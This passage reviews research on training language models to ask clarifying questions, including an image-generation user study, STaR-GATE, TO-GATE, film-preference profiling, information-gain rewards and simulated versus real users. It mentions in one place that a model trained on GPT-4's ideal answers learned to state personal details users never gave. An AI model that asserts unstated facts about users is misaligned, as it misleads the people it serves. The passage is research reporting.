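Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 real people used both the original model and the copy trained with patient users. Each person did three rounds with each model, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system then generated one image.

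The researchers measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the images and texts, with 1 as the maximum. The table shows averages per round. The gains show how much the result improved after the questions, relative to the person's original request.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between the image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
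| Gain in similarity between the text and the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained model's questions improved the result about twice as much, and people answered fewer of them. For the same photograph and the same number of questions, its advantage was 0.014 for images and 0.034 for descriptions. Both differences were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between rounds. The model a person used accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the gains.

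People saved time only because they answered fewer questions. Rounds with the same number of questions took about equally long with either model. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers to them were about 17 words longer.

The researchers suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough. The better images fit that explanation, but longer questions may also have put people off. The study didn't measure mental effort or ask people which images they preferred, so it can't show whether they found the trained model less tiring or its images more satisfying.

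### Rewarding the ideal answer

STaR-GATE uses a different training signal. It builds on GATE, in which a language model writes its own questions, and trains a small model, Mistral 7B, to write better ones. GPT-4 reads a description of an invented person, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn who loves indie music, and writes an ideal answer to that person's request. The small model can't see the description, so it puts its questions to another model playing the person. It holds ten conversations about each request and is trained on the one that makes the ideal answer most probable.

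GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of cases after two rounds of training. When the trained model led the conversation but the original model wrote the answer, the figure peaked at 57%. Much of the gain therefore came from the trained model's better use of what the person had said, and less came from its questions.

Andukuri and colleagues had to train the model on its own final answers as well as its questions, because otherwise it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, it learned to state personal details that users had never mentioned, because GPT-4 had seen a full description of each user.

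STaR-GATE learns only from the best conversations. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) also uses the worst conversation about each request, so the model learns which questions to avoid. It trains the questions and final answers with separate weights. The TO-GATE model won 83.2% of comparisons with the original model, against 73.8% for STaR-GATE in the same test. Each figure is an average over both orders of presenting the answers. The order mattered a lot, since TO-GATE won 89.9% of comparisons in one order and 76.3% in the other.

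Both methods reward questions that make one particular text more probable. A question that leads to an equally suitable answer gets little reward if GPT-4 wrote something different. Neither method penalizes questions for taking up the person's time, and STaR-GATE sets the length of each conversation at random, so its model doesn't learn when to stop asking questions.

### Rebuilding a profile

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a small model at Google to rebuild a profile of someone's taste in films by asking questions. They removed one piece of information at a time from a complete profile, from the most specific to the most general. For one user, they first removed a limited interest in animated musicals, then favourite directors, until only genres remained. At each step, a larger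 model wrote a question that would bring back the missing piece. The small model then learned the sequence in reverse, starting with genres and working towards the details.

The researchers let the trained model ask a simulated user up to ten questions and measured how closely the resulting profile matched the true one. ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording, rose from 0.40 to 0.68. BLEU, a similar score, rose from 0.28 to 0.49.

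This method trains the model to imitate example questions, so the model isn't rewarded for getting useful answers. It asks general questions first even when a specific one would get more information. The scores also count a recovered detail whether or not it would change which film the system recommends.

### Rewarding reduced uncertainty

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to help agents that use tools, such as a customer service agent that looks up and changes orders. After a tool returns a result, the helper can ask the customer a question. Its reward is:

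reward = average log-probability of the goal's words after the answer − the same average before the question

If the average rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the reward is 0.3, which makes each word of the customer's true goal about 35% more probable on average. Staying silent gets a reward of 0, and the reward for a distracting question can be negative. This gives the helper a reason not to ask, which most of the other methods don't provide.

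Across five agents, the share of completed tasks rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, and the agents took only 0.3 more steps per task. The gain was 1.4 points on shop tasks, the kind used in training, and 5.4 points on airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the 5.4-point gain amounts to fewer than three extra tasks per agent on average.

For one of the agents, Qwen3-8B, the researchers also tried rewarding the helper for questions that a language model judged to be good. The agent's success rate fell to 13.2%, compared with 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the information reward. This supports the idea that judging a question by itself is a poor way to train a model to ask better ones. But the agent completed only 18% of tasks even when it had the customer's full request from the start, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information.

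The reward measures information about the whole goal but doesn't account for the stakes, so learning the colour of a shirt could earn as much as learning that the customer wants to cancel the order. The helper also responds only after a tool call, which is too late to prevent a harmful first action.

### Simulated users and real ones

In all these methods, the simulated user answers from a fixed description, so it can't change its mind or form a preference in response to a question, as people often do. When the image description didn't mention something, the simulated user was told to state no preference, whereas a person might make up an answer on the spot. Even the impatient simulated users stopped at random, regardless of how good the questions were. A model trained with them can learn to ask important questions early, but it can't learn which questions make people give up.

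*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on τ-bench, the customer service tasks that Deng and colleagues adapted. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so agents completed more tasks with them than with people. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic users. Researchers nevertheless keep training assistants with models that play the user, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

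A model can also adapt to one particular simulator. STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to 65% and 62% when other models simulated the person.

Of the training studies described here, only the image study tested its trained model with real people. The gains from simulated future turns, STaR-GATE, TO-GATE, the film profiles and the information reward all come from simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues mention two related projects involving people. CollabLLM, which rewards an assistant for how a simulated conversation turns out, included writing tasks with real users. UserRL, which trains assistants on tasks such as travel planning, tested its assistant with only five people.

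The image study confirms that a model can learn from simulated users how to ask questions that help real users. But its participants could answer a question about the colour of the sky by looking at a photograph, while the manager has nothing to consult when the software asks whether a reply sounds warm enough. All the trained models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how much the training would help larger models.

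Pranav M R and colleagues suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information it still has to convey. This would match the behavior of their participants, who answered fewer questions when the questions were better.
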